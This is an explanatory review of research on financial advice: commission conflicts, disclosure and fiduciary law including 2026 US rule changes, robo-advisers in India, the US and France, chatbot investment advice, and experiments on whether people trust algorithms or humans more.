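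A second paper, *Financial Advice and Bank Profits* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2015), found that advised trades were larger than trades made without advice and earned the bank more. The bank's advisers received a salary and a bonus that depended partly on the fees and commissions they brought in. Advised trades were also more likely to involve the bank's own funds or structured products, which are packaged investments with payoffs tied to the price of something else, such as a share. These products made the bank the most money, and the paper cites an American estimate that one popular type of structured product was overpriced by about 8%.

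Clients might contact an adviser only when they already plan to buy a complicated product, so the adviser wouldn't be the cause of the purchase. Hoechle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only trades that followed contact initiated by the adviser, and the main results held. The published version (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2018) also reports that advised clients performed worse overall than independent ones, but this evidence is weaker because it compares different people.

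In the bank's records, only 5.2% of about 41,000 clients made a trade within five days of an advisory contact during three and a half years, and even they made three-quarters of their trades independently. When clients did trade within five days of a contact, and the bank had recorded which securities the adviser discussed, more than 90% of the trades involved one of those securities. That figure excludes clients who heard the advice and didn't trade, so it isn't comparable with the German trial's completion rate of less than 20%. Unlike the German brokerage's advisers, though, an adviser on commission has a reason to call the client and help with the order, so conflicted advice may change more portfolios than free advice even if it is worse.

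### The White House estimate

In 2015 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that conflicted advice cost Americans about $17 billion a year in retirement savings. The behavioural science organisation ideas42 gives the same figure in *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), along with an average loss of 1% in annual returns. The total is 1% of roughly $1.7 trillion in savings. Reuter (2015) testified to the Labor Department that the council had used two of his papers, including the Oregon study, and had described their findings accurately.

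The estimate is only as reliable as the 1% figure it uses. Much of the research on broker-sold funds compares them with funds that investors buy directly, which implicitly assumes that broker clients would otherwise have invested like people who don't need a broker. Chalmers and Reuter reject that assumption. Some clients would otherwise have left the money in cash, and using a broker could have left them better off. The estimate also omits any benefit from advisers persuading people to save more or reduce their taxes.

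These objections don't show that the figure is too high. In Oregon, where the researchers defined the alternative more carefully, the risk-adjusted loss was about twice as large. But that result comes from one plan over 11 years, with a good default fund as the comparison. The $17 billion is best read as a rough indication of scale, because the total would be about $8.5 billion if the average loss were 0.5% and $34 billion if it were 2%.

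### Do advisers believe their own advice?

Advisers may give bad advice because they believe in it, as well as because of commission. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero examined the personal accounts of Canadian advisers. Many traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive active funds with their own money, as they did with their clients'. They continued to do so after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

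Bhattacharya and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains their Hong Kong results, because every adviser had passed a licensing exam. This argument is weak because someone can pass an exam on diversification and still believe they can pick winning shares. The pattern of recommendations is better evidence against ignorance. An adviser who sincerely believes in individual shares should recommend them to men and women alike, and one who believes in active funds has little reason to praise an index portfolio first.

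Both explanations are probably partly right. A firm that earns its money from commission will tend to hire and keep people who believe in what it sells, and those people may well sell more. The mix matters for policy because banning commission or imposing a legal duty to the client could change the behaviour of an adviser who knows the advice is poor, but is less likely to change that of an adviser who personally buys the same funds and already feels loyal to the client.

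### When expensive advice is better than none

The best-known defence of expensive advisers comes from Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, who compare advisers to doctors. Many people find investing frightening and would keep everything in cash on their own. A trusted adviser makes the risk easier to bear, so the client buys shares and earns a higher expected return. In the model, the fee splits this gain between adviser and client, so both are better off even if the fund is expensive.

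Investors who would otherwise hold cash can end up much better off by paying for advice. If cash earns 2% a year, $100,000 grows to about $181,000 in 30 years. An investor who earns 5% a year after paying an extra percentage point for advice has about $432,000. The extra $251,000 is compensation for risk and could turn out much smaller, but it shows why comparing an advised portfolio with a perfect one can be misleading.

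Some evidence supports the idea. Boston advisers recommended holding an average of 66% in shares. In Oregon, before target-date funds were available, among people predicted to use a broker, those who did took considerably more market risk than those who didn't. In the 2020 version of Chalmers and Reuter's paper, the broker users' portfolios moved about 0.2% more for each 1% move in the market. Chalmers and Reuter note that people who didn't use a broker may have been more comfortable with risk, in which case the brokers' true effect was larger. But some may have avoided brokers because they wanted to stay in cash, which would make the estimate too high.

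The defence is much weaker when a decent default is available. Target-date funds gave the Oregon savers about as much exposure to shares as brokers did, without the brokers' fees. Outside a workplace plan, where nobody chooses a fund for the saver, a conflicted adviser may still be better than no adviser. But the client benefits mainly from the first move out of cash, and pays the extra cost every year.

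### Disclosure

The mildest remedy is to make advisers reveal what they earn, so that clients can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict than when it was secret. Participants who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and they earned less than those who weren't told.

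Suppose the jar holds $15 and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest says it holds $20. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $24, perhaps because misleading a listener who has been warned seems more acceptable, or because the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice. If the listener then subtracts $2, disclosure has raised the estimate from $20 to $22, further from the true amount.

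The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does. A real adviser may want the client to return next year, and a real client may go elsewhere because of the disclosure, which participants couldn't do.

Outside the laboratory, many clients don't seem to absorb information about their adviser's pay. Hoechle and colleagues cite a survey in which only 23% of the Oregon broker clients said they understood how much their adviser earned from their account. They also cite a European survey in which 18% of people who had bought financial products said the adviser's pay affected their confidence in the advice. A disclosure showing the cost in money over 30 years might work better than a percentage, but neither survey tested that.

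### Fiduciary duty and the law in 2026

A stronger remedy is a fiduciary duty, which legally requires an adviser to put the client's interests first. Schoar told Institutional Investor that advisers with this duty were much less likely to encourage mistakes or push expensive funds. The auditors in that study brought scripted portfolios, so differences between clients probably don't explain the gap. But advisers choose where to work, and those who dislike selling may prefer firms with a fiduciary duty. Imposing the duty on every broker might therefore achieve less than the comparison suggests.

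The United States has abandoned a 2024 Labor Department rule that would have made many more brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Two federal courts suspended the rule before it took effect. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down on 12 March 2026, and the Northern District of Texas did the same on 17 March. No one opposed either motion for final judgment.

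The next day the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule and said it had no current plans for another. It objected that the rule covered salespeople who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the customer. According to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*, a 1975 test applies again. Under that test, someone is a fiduciary only if they give investment advice regularly, for a fee or other payment, and with a mutual understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions and will fit the particular plan's needs.

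The words "on a regular basis" exclude one-off advice. A broker may advise only once on moving a workplace pension into an individual account, though this is often the largest financial decision a person makes. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) says the government is leaving such recommendations to existing rules. The main one is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending securities but still lets them earn commission. State best-interest standards also remain, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

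The UK's financial regulator has gone further. Since the end of 2012, it has banned firms from taking commission from product providers for new investment advice to retail clients, who pay an agreed fee instead. Advisers can still earn commission on mortgages and life insurance. The ban removes commission as a reason to recommend one fund over another, but a visible fee may put off people with small savings, including the nervous savers Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny describe.

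The effect of a ban also depends on which advisers and payments it covers. Hoechle and colleagues point out that the European Union's 2014 reforms applied only to advisers who call themselves independent, and only to payments from other companies. A bank could still reward its staff for selling its own funds, which were among the most profitable products in the Swiss data.

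## Robo-advisers with real accounts

In the German trial, clients had to place a long list of trades themselves, and on average they carried out less than a fifth of the recommendations. A robo-adviser can do most of that work. Some services propose trades and wait for the client's approval, while others trade automatically once the client has signed up. Researchers have studied both kinds in people's real accounts.

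| Service | What the client had to do | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share-portfolio tool at an Indian broker | Click once to approve a batch of trades | The same clients before and after, and clients who missed a call promoting the tool |
| Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, US | Accept a plan, after which trading was automatic | The same clients before and after |
| A large US robo-adviser that cut its minimum balance | Hand over control | Savers whom the lower minimum let in |
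| Adviser for French employee savings plans | Accept a first portfolio, then approve each later adjustment | Employees who tried the service but didn't subscribe |

### A one-click tool in India

In July 2015 an Indian brokerage gave its clients free access to a portfolio optimiser, the kind of software that produced the German recommendations. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) describes how the tool loaded the client's shares, used three years of daily prices to estimate how they moved together, and proposed the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. It could also add as many as 15 heavily traded shares. The client could then place all the trades with one click. The clients already had human advisers, as CFA Institute (2019) notes in its summary of the study.

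The effects depended on how many shares a client already owned. Clients with one or two shares roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and did better relative to the market. Clients with more than ten ended up with slightly fewer. They also traded more and paid more in trading fees, but their returns didn't improve.

Although clients could trade with one click, only about 38% of those with one or two stocks held more different stocks in the month after using the tool. The others may have rejected the proposal, or accepted one that changed only the proportions of the stocks they already held.

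Clients who open a portfolio optimiser may already be planning changes, so D'Acunto and colleagues used the broker's phone records. On certain days the broker asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom advisers called the same day but who didn't answer.

In this comparison, clients who held shares in only a few companies still bought shares in more, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The evidence that the tool made portfolios safer is therefore weak, and lower risk is the main reason to spread money across more companies. The abstract of the published version (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) still lists lower volatility among the benefits for undiversified clients.

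The phone comparison is also flawed because it leaves out people who answered but declined to use the tool. Those who agreed to use it were probably keener to change their portfolios than those who missed the call. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would have reduced this problem.

The tool also reduced the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep shares that have lost it. Before using the tool, clients sold their winners at a rate about 2 percentage points higher than their losers. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about 0.6 points. This result held up in the phone comparison, though some of the reduction may be mechanical, since the optimiser was choosing what to sell.

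### Handing over control at Vanguard

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studies about 55,000 clients of the American fund company Vanguard who had managed their own investments and then joined its advice service between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 64 and their median portfolio was about $408,000. The software drew up a plan based on the client's goals and risk tolerance, and a human adviser explained it. If the client accepted, the software placed the trades and checked the portfolio every three months.

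The biggest difference from the German trial is that everyone who enrolled got the recommended portfolio. People dropped out before enrolling instead. Of about 319,000 Vanguard clients who had shown some interest in the service, 31% joined.

Six months after joining, the average client had 81% of their fund holdings in index funds, up from 46%, and 31% in international funds, up from 11%. Cash had fallen from 19% of the portfolio to 2%. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.38 because volatility fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, while expected returns fell only slightly.

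Rossi and Utkus list lower fees among the benefits, but only the charges inside the funds fell, from 0.23% to 0.10% a year. Vanguard also charged 0.30% a year for the advice on accounts below $5 million, so the total cost rose to about 0.40%, which is roughly $690 a year more on the median portfolio.

The reported Sharpe ratios leave these costs out, because the researchers estimated expected returns from how each holding moves with a world share index. Dividing the average expected return by the average volatility gives a rise in the ratio from 0.35 to 0.39. After all fees, the same rough calculation gives a rise from 0.32 to 0.34, so fees remove about two-thirds of the gain. Clients also got other benefits, including retirement planning and about six hours of saved time a year. Rossi and Utkus value that time at roughly $450, but they assume that clients still earn a salary, which is doubtful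 at an average age of 64.

Clients who had owned no shares gained by far the most, with an increase of almost 0.3 in their Sharpe ratio. This is partly because cash earns roughly the risk-free rate, so its Sharpe ratio is close to zero and almost any diversified portfolio will beat it. Some of these clients may have had good reasons to hold cash. The best 5% of self-managed portfolios already had ratios above 0.40, about the same as a typical advised portfolio. Their owners had little to gain from better diversification and would still have paid the fee.

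Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive because clients chose to sign up. Self-selection is less of a problem here than in most studies of advice, since the clients hadn't seen the algorithm that picked their new portfolios. But it's still unclear what they would have done if they hadn't signed up.

### Smaller savers

Vanguard's typical client was wealthy. Reher and Sokolinski studied another large American robo-adviser, which managed clients' portfolios itself, after it lowered the minimum balance needed to open an account. According to the summary in Brière and Bianchi (2022), *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, the share of middle-class clients rose significantly, and these clients invested more in risky assets and had higher expected returns.

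This design helps because people gained access through the company's decision to lower its minimum, rather than through a change in their own lives that might also have affected how they invest. However, the higher expected return largely compensates investors for taking more risk, and a lower minimum doesn't help people who have no savings to invest.

The French savers had even less, with an average balance of €7,654 and a median of only €819. Each year their employers gave them a sum to invest in a menu of funds, and they couldn't normally withdraw it for five years or until retirement. In 2017 the asset manager Amundi added a robo-adviser. Savers answered questions about their experience, time horizon and attitude to risk, and the software proposed a portfolio from the same menu. If they accepted, it made the switch. It later emailed them whenever their portfolio drifted too far from its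 target, and they had to log in and approve the correction.

Few people subscribed. By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access, 190,000 had started signing up and 14,576 (2.25% of those with access) had finished. People were more likely to subscribe when the proposed portfolio was very different from their own. They had to pay for the service and may have seen no point in paying for a small change.

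Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, compared employees who subscribed to a robo-adviser with employees who filled in its questionnaire and then declined. Subscribing raised the share of the portfolio in equities by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 22%, and raised realised returns by about 2 percentage points a year. Their 2022 draft compared subscribers with employees who were never offered the service, and estimated an equity increase of 8.7 points. The two analyses cover different years, but the different comparison groups may explain much of the gap, since people who start a questionnaire about their investments are already thinking about changing them.

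If take-up remained at 2.25%, a 3-point effect on subscribers would average less than 0.1 points across everyone offered the service. But the service reached savers who normally get no advice, and the 2022 draft found larger gains among those with small balances, low bonuses and little in shares. The extra trading had no direct cost for them because the plans had no trading fees.

The 2-point increase in returns is hard to explain. Even if shares beat the other funds by 10 points a year, holding 3 points more in shares would add only 0.3 points. Bianchi and Brière attribute about half of the increase to rebalancing, or selling what has risen and buying what has fallen to get back to the target. They estimated this by comparing subscribers with 1,295 non-subscribers whose proportion of shares was already close to what the software proposed. Rebalancing raises returns when prices bounce back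 quickly, as they did after the crash of early 2020. It can lose money when a trend continues, so an effect this large may not recur in other years.

### Does the client need to give up control?

Rossi and Utkus conclude that automatic implementation is crucial for advice to work, citing the German trial. In the French data, letting people keep the final say appears to cost them little. Bianchi and Brière calculated that subscribers would have earned an extra 0.05% a year, or about €4 on the average balance, if the software had rebalanced automatically at every alert. In the published version (Bianchi and Brière, 2026), they also describe the cost as small on average.

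Who carries out the trades could explain the difference between these findings. The French savers approved a change on a website and the software carried it out, while the German clients had to place every trade themselves. This explanation is untested, because no study here gave similar people the same advice and randomly made the trading automatic for some.

Requiring savers' approval may also do more harm in a long slump. In a Toulouse School of Economics interview, *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi says that savers were much less likely to follow alerts when share prices were falling. Following an alert at such times usually means buying more shares, just when many savers least want to. The study covered about five years, and the one severe crash in that period was short.

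The companies were closely involved in both projects. Brière works for Amundi, and Utkus was a researcher at Vanguard until 2020. These ties gave the researchers unusually detailed data, but they are also a reason to want similar studies from people outside the firms.

### What human contact adds

Vanguard's service combines software with human advisers, and wealthier clients get more contact with an adviser. Clients with less than $500,000 had no dedicated adviser, and 76% of them were still using the service after four years. The figure was 83% for clients with $500,000 to $1 million, who had a dedicated adviser, and almost 90% for those with $1 million to $5 million, whose advisers were more experienced and had fewer clients. Wealth itself could explain some of the difference in how many clients stayed.

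Greig, Ramadorai, Rossi, Utkus and Walther found a better comparison, which Rossi (2023) presents in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*. A scheduling system matched new clients with more than $500,000 to advisers according to when both were free, so the match was close to random. The researchers divided the advisers into two groups by how many of their clients stayed. They left each client out when rating that client's own adviser, so the client's decision to quit didn't affect the rating. The two groups' clients were similar, apart from small differences in age, sex and years with Vanguard.

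| Adviser group | Clients leaving per month after a rising market | After a falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Lower retention | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| Higher retention | 0.28% | 0.30% |

Some advisers were better than others at retaining clients, and their clients hardly reacted to falling markets. But returns did not depend on which adviser a client had, so the advisers contributed by keeping people in the service.

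The researchers use these patterns to separate three reasons for rejecting an automated service. People may dislike using it however well it performs, they may expect it to perform badly, or they may be unsure how good it is. Leaving out random variation, a client in their model quits when

$$(1-k)\,b + k\,y < d$$

where *b* is how good the client thought the service was at sign-up, *y* is how well it has done since, and *d* is the minimum quality the client will put up with. A person who dislikes automation has a high *d*, and a pessimist has a low *b*. The weight *k* on recent performance is larger for clients who were unsure to begin with.

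Suppose a client will keep a service only if they expect it to beat the alternative by at least 1 percentage point a year. They expect it to win by 3 points, but in the first year it trails the alternative by 4. A client who was unsure of their expectation might give it and the bad year equal weight, which lowers their estimate to −0.5 points, so they leave. A more confident client who gives the bad year a weight of only 0.1 has a new estimate of 2.3 points and stays. A client who expected an advantage of only 0.5 points to begin with would leave even without a bad year.

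Uncertainty therefore shows up as a reaction to falling markets, and this reaction was about 90% weaker among clients of the advisers who kept more of their clients. Distaste and pessimism are harder to tell apart, because both make people leave in ordinary times. To separate them, the researchers compared newer and longer-standing clients. First impressions should matter less as clients see more of the service's results, while a dislike of automation can last. If these advisers helped mainly by making clients more optimistic, their advantage should shrink with time. But they had about a fifth fewer departures in both groups, so the researchers conclude that distaste matters more than pessimism.

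"Distaste" is a loose label, though, because in this model it covers anything that makes people leave regardless of performance, including the fee or a need for the money. All these clients also had a human adviser, so the study compares more and less successful advisers and can't show what would happen without one. Laboratory tests of algorithm aversion can directly compare people with and without a human adviser, but they rarely last long enough for researchers to see anyone quit.

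### An online trial with debts

Economists at the FCA tested a simple automated tool that recommends how to repay debts, rather than how to invest. They ran a randomised online experiment with nearly 3,500 participants representative of the UK population, and did not study account data. According to Bahr's report in Professional Adviser, the tool significantly improved people's repayment decisions.

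Debt repayment suits a simple tool because it often has a right answer. Suppose someone owes £2,000 on each of two cards, one charging 35% interest and the other 20%, and has £500 left after the minimum payments. Putting the £500 towards the 35% card saves about £175 in interest over a year, compared with £100 for the 20% card.

Many participants said they would pay more for the tool than it would save them. The FCA's economists suggest that juggling debts is mentally taxing and that the tool relieves this strain. That's plausible, but people often overstate what they would pay. The experiment also can't show whether people would keep using the tool on their own cards every month, or whether they'd have any money left to repay with.

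### From robo-advisers to chatbots

A chatbot that only gives advice leaves its user, much like the German clients, to do all the work of acting on it, whether the advice is good or bad. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish robo-advisers, which often manage money or keep in touch with the client, from the one-off recommendations by GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o that they tested in spring 2024.

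Chatbot advice would therefore probably have smaller effects than the robo-advisers did. If a chatbot recommended the Vanguard portfolios and users made a fifth of the changes, the share of their funds in index funds would rise from 46% to about 53%, instead of 81%. The French estimate that approval costs only 0.05% a year wouldn't apply to chatbots, because it assumes that the software places the trades once the saver agrees.

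Chatbots are also less consistent. A robo-adviser with fixed rules should recommend the same portfolio to two people who answer its questions the same way. When Choi and colleagues gave the two GPT models identical information about 11 pension products, one recommended a fairly aggressive portfolio and the other a cautious one. So evidence that Vanguard's clients became better diversified can't show that a chatbot's users would too.

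The pattern of who benefits is more likely to carry over. People who hold only cash or one or two shares have the most to gain from any competent advice, while people with a low-cost, diversified portfolio have little to gain. Reminders may also help, since the French alerts led people to log in and rebalance. A chatbot with access to linked accounts could send similar alerts, though the French results suggest people would often ignore them in a falling market.

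Chatbots do cost less. A user who bought suitable index funds on a chatbot's advice and kept them would avoid Vanguard's 0.30% advisory fee, about $1,200 a year on the median account in the study. A chatbot could be the better deal for someone who reliably follows through on advice.

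## Whether people follow a machine less or more than a person

Free advice from a chatbot helps only people who act on it, and some may discount advice because a machine produced it. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people do this. One found algorithm aversion (relying less on a machine than on a person), and the other found algorithm appreciation (relying more on the machine). Neither was about personal finance, but the differences between them help explain the financial experiments that followed.

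### Abandoning a model after seeing its mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that compared a statistical model with a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict the percentile at which real MBA students had ranked among their classmates.

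The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

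In the paid round, the model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and would have earned them $1.78 rather than $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

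The pattern held when the model outperformed people by much more. In an online study of 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. The model was off by about 4 places and people by about 8, yet those who had seen both perform were again less likely to choose the model.

People who had expected the model to be nearly perfect could reasonably lose some confidence in it. That doesn't justify switching to a worse forecaster, though, and those who saw both sets of predictions could compare them directly. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes a possible explanation from later work by Dietvorst and Bharti. People may care a lot about the difference between a perfect answer and a small error, but little about the difference between a large error and a larger one. They would then accept worse accuracy on average for a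 better chance of being almost exactly right. An investor who thinks this way might prefer picking shares to holding a diversified portfolio.

### Giving more weight to advice called algorithmic

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some people read that this was the average of other people's guesses, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses.

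People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a person. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would have moved to about 172 in the first case and 175 in the second. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

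Even so, participants made too little use of the algorithm. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the one person's estimate about the same weight as their own, or 0.5, and the combined estimate a weight close to 1. They gave the one person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the combined estimate 0.34.

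### Why the two findings are compatible

The most important difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on accuracy. They point out that in the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent, so the findings broadly agree when people haven't seen errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore just confidence in one's own judgement, which would also lead people to reject a human adviser.

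Expertise makes people less open to advice of any kind. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms when forecasting events such as Brexit. They ended up less accurate than members of the public who received the same algorithmic advice. The German brokerage clients, who had chosen to invest without an adviser, may have been more like these professionals than like the average participant.

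People are also more willing to use an algorithm if they can partly overrule it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' maths scores and told them that a model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace half of the predictions.

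People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by less than 5 on average, so they kept most of the model's accuracy. This is encouraging for services like the French robo-adviser, which asked savers to approve each change. An approval step might attract enough clients to outweigh the trades missed, although nobody in the French study had the option of a fully automatic service.

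Feedback can make algorithms more popular. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that it had this effect in studies where people extended a series of past values, while other studies found that it turned people against algorithms. They suggest that the results may differ because the first group of studies measured how much advice people took, while the second asked people to choose a source.

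### Choosing a professional but following ChatGPT

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) also found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, although most picked the professional in an experiment that let them choose their adviser. Participants were also more satisfied with ChatGPT's recommendations. The three experiments included 1,176 people in total, and real payments depended on their investment decisions.

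These results are compatible because people choose an adviser before they see any advice, but decide whether to follow a recommendation after reading it. When choosing, they have to rely on what they expect from a professional or a chatbot. Merkle concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they see what it recommends.

Suppose 65 out of 100 people choose the professional over ChatGPT, but people follow 50% of the professional's recommendations and 60% of ChatGPT's, whichever adviser they would have chosen. If each person gets one recommendation from the adviser they want, about 54 will follow it. If everyone gets one from ChatGPT, 60 will. Someone who looked only at a survey of preferences would expect more people to follow the advice in the first case.

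The higher rate for ChatGPT may be due to its advice rather than its name. The recommendations came from different sources, so ChatGPT's may have been clearer or closer to what participants already wanted. Logg and colleagues ruled this out by using identical advice. The combined effect of label and content may be more useful to a bank deciding whether to offer a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of how people feel about machines.

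People may also want more from an adviser than a recommendation. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI at solving their problem. But embarrassment can push people towards AI, because admitting a costly mistake to a human expert risks that person's judgement. Someone who considers a human adviser better might therefore still tell a chatbot about a gambling debt first.

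When Merkle's participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, their tendency to follow ChatGPT more than the professional weakened. Merkle argues that the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. The 2015 forecasting studies had a similar result, but investment returns are a much poorer guide to quality than 15 predictions checked against the truth.

Early results can be a misleading guide to an adviser's quality. Suppose a recommended portfolio is expected to beat the alternative by 1 percentage point a year, and the gap between their annual returns has a standard deviation of 10 points. If those gaps are normally distributed and independent from year to year, the better portfolio will do worse in about 46% of years. It also has about a one in three chance of being behind after 20 years. People who judge an adviser by the first year's return will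 therefore often leave a good one, whether it's a person or a chatbot.

Not every financial experiment has found that people favour ChatGPT. In a study of 600 people described in Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?*, participants reacted negatively to market analysts' forecasts when told that ChatGPT was involved. The researchers still concluded that a forecast's content matters more than its source. An analyst's forecast isn't a personal recommendation, so this result doesn't directly contradict Merkle's.

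### The Ontario experiment: good and bad advice under three labels

The Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial regulator, published a much larger test in its 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*. In it, 7,771 Canadian adults divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, fixed income and cash. After answering three questions about their age, time horizon and attitude to risk, participants learned whether they were growth, balanced or conservative investors.

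Most then received a suggestion from a fictitious firm, attributed to a person called Alex, to Alex using an AI tool, or to an AI tool called Kai. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so the experiment tested the label and not the output of any AI model. Some suggestions were sound and others were plainly unsuitable, such as telling a conservative investor to put 75% in shares.

The label made little difference. People deviated from the AI tool's suggestion 3.5% less than from the human's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They followed the blended source most closely, deviating 8.9% less than with the human alone, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.037, against a cut-off of 0.0125 adjusted for several comparisons). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a human with an AI tool. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025)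 tests that combination with customers of a German savings bank.

The first test of whether people notice bad advice failed because the unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, about what participants wanted to hold anyway. Participants therefore followed the unsound suggestions more closely than the sound ones. Three months later the researchers recruited new participants, reduced the cash in the unsound suggestions to 5% and added a group with no advice. These participants deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones.

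That figure overstates how well people spotted bad advice. The table shows the percentage the adviser suggested investing in shares and the average percentage participants chose.

| Investor type | Sound advice: suggested, then chosen | Unsound advice: suggested, then chosen | Chosen without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 80%, 63% | 15%, 50% | 57% |
| Balanced | 60%, 47% | 20%, 35% | 41% |
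| Conservative | 20%, 28% | 75%, 45% | 35% |

Growth investors who received no advice put 57% in shares, 23 percentage points from the sound suggestion and 42 from the unsound one. People who ignored the advice completely would therefore have seemed to follow the sound suggestion more closely. Comparing people who received the unsound advice with people who received none is a better way to measure its effect.

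Unsound advice moved the share allocation 6 to 10 percentage points towards the suggestion, and sound advice moved it 6 or 7 points. People moved 17% to 29% of the way to the suggested allocation when the advice was unsound, and 26% to 47% of the way when it was sound. They seem to have discounted the unsound advice somewhat, but because it was more extreme, it moved their money at least as far. The average conservative investor who received unsound advice put about $9,000 of the $20,000 in shares instead of $7,000.

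The estimates for unsound advice are more reliable because the researchers recruited those participants at the same time as the group without advice. The group that received sound advice took part three months earlier, though the commission reports no major market events in between.

The researchers found no sign that people were better at rejecting bad advice from one source than from another. Participants' stated trust reflected the quality of the advice even less than their allocations did. It was moderately high in every group, and the largest difference, between sound human advice and unsound AI advice, was only 2.8%.

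Real clients might follow a human adviser more closely than these participants did, since they have often worked with the adviser for years. The commission expects this too. Kai was probably closer to the real experience of using an AI tool, since people often have no relationship with the provider.

### Refusing a robo-adviser that is always right

Whereas the advice in Ontario was sometimes bad, *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz et al., 2022) tested whether people would use an algorithm that always made the best available choice. In April 2022, 160 German university students made four investment decisions each and could hand any of them to a robo-adviser. The students were told in the instructions that it made optimal use of all the relevant information.

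The first task shows what the robo-adviser was good at. Students had to buy two shares, choosing from two companies. Each company independently had a 50% chance of paying a dividend of 8 units and otherwise paid nothing. The student's payment was the total dividend divided by the variance of the portfolio, a measure of how widely its results spread:

$$\text{two shares in one company: } \frac{8}{64} = 0.125 \qquad \text{one share in each: } \frac{8}{32} = 0.25$$

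Splitting the money leaves the expected dividend at 8 units but halves the variance, which doubles the expected payment. The robo-adviser always split the money in this task. In two later tasks, the two companies' dividends rose and fell together, so splitting the money didn't help and the robo-adviser bought only the less variable share.

Students used the robo-adviser for only 40% of decisions. The 53 who never used it chose portfolios with an expected payment of €6.36 on average, compared with €8.13 for the 34 who used it every time. The robo-adviser would have chosen the same portfolios for anyone, so self-selection can't explain this gap.

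Half the students decided on behalf of another participant, who could later ask them to justify their choices. They took more care, choosing the best portfolio in 41% of the decisions they made themselves, compared with 30% for students investing for their own benefit. But they were no more likely to use the robo-adviser.

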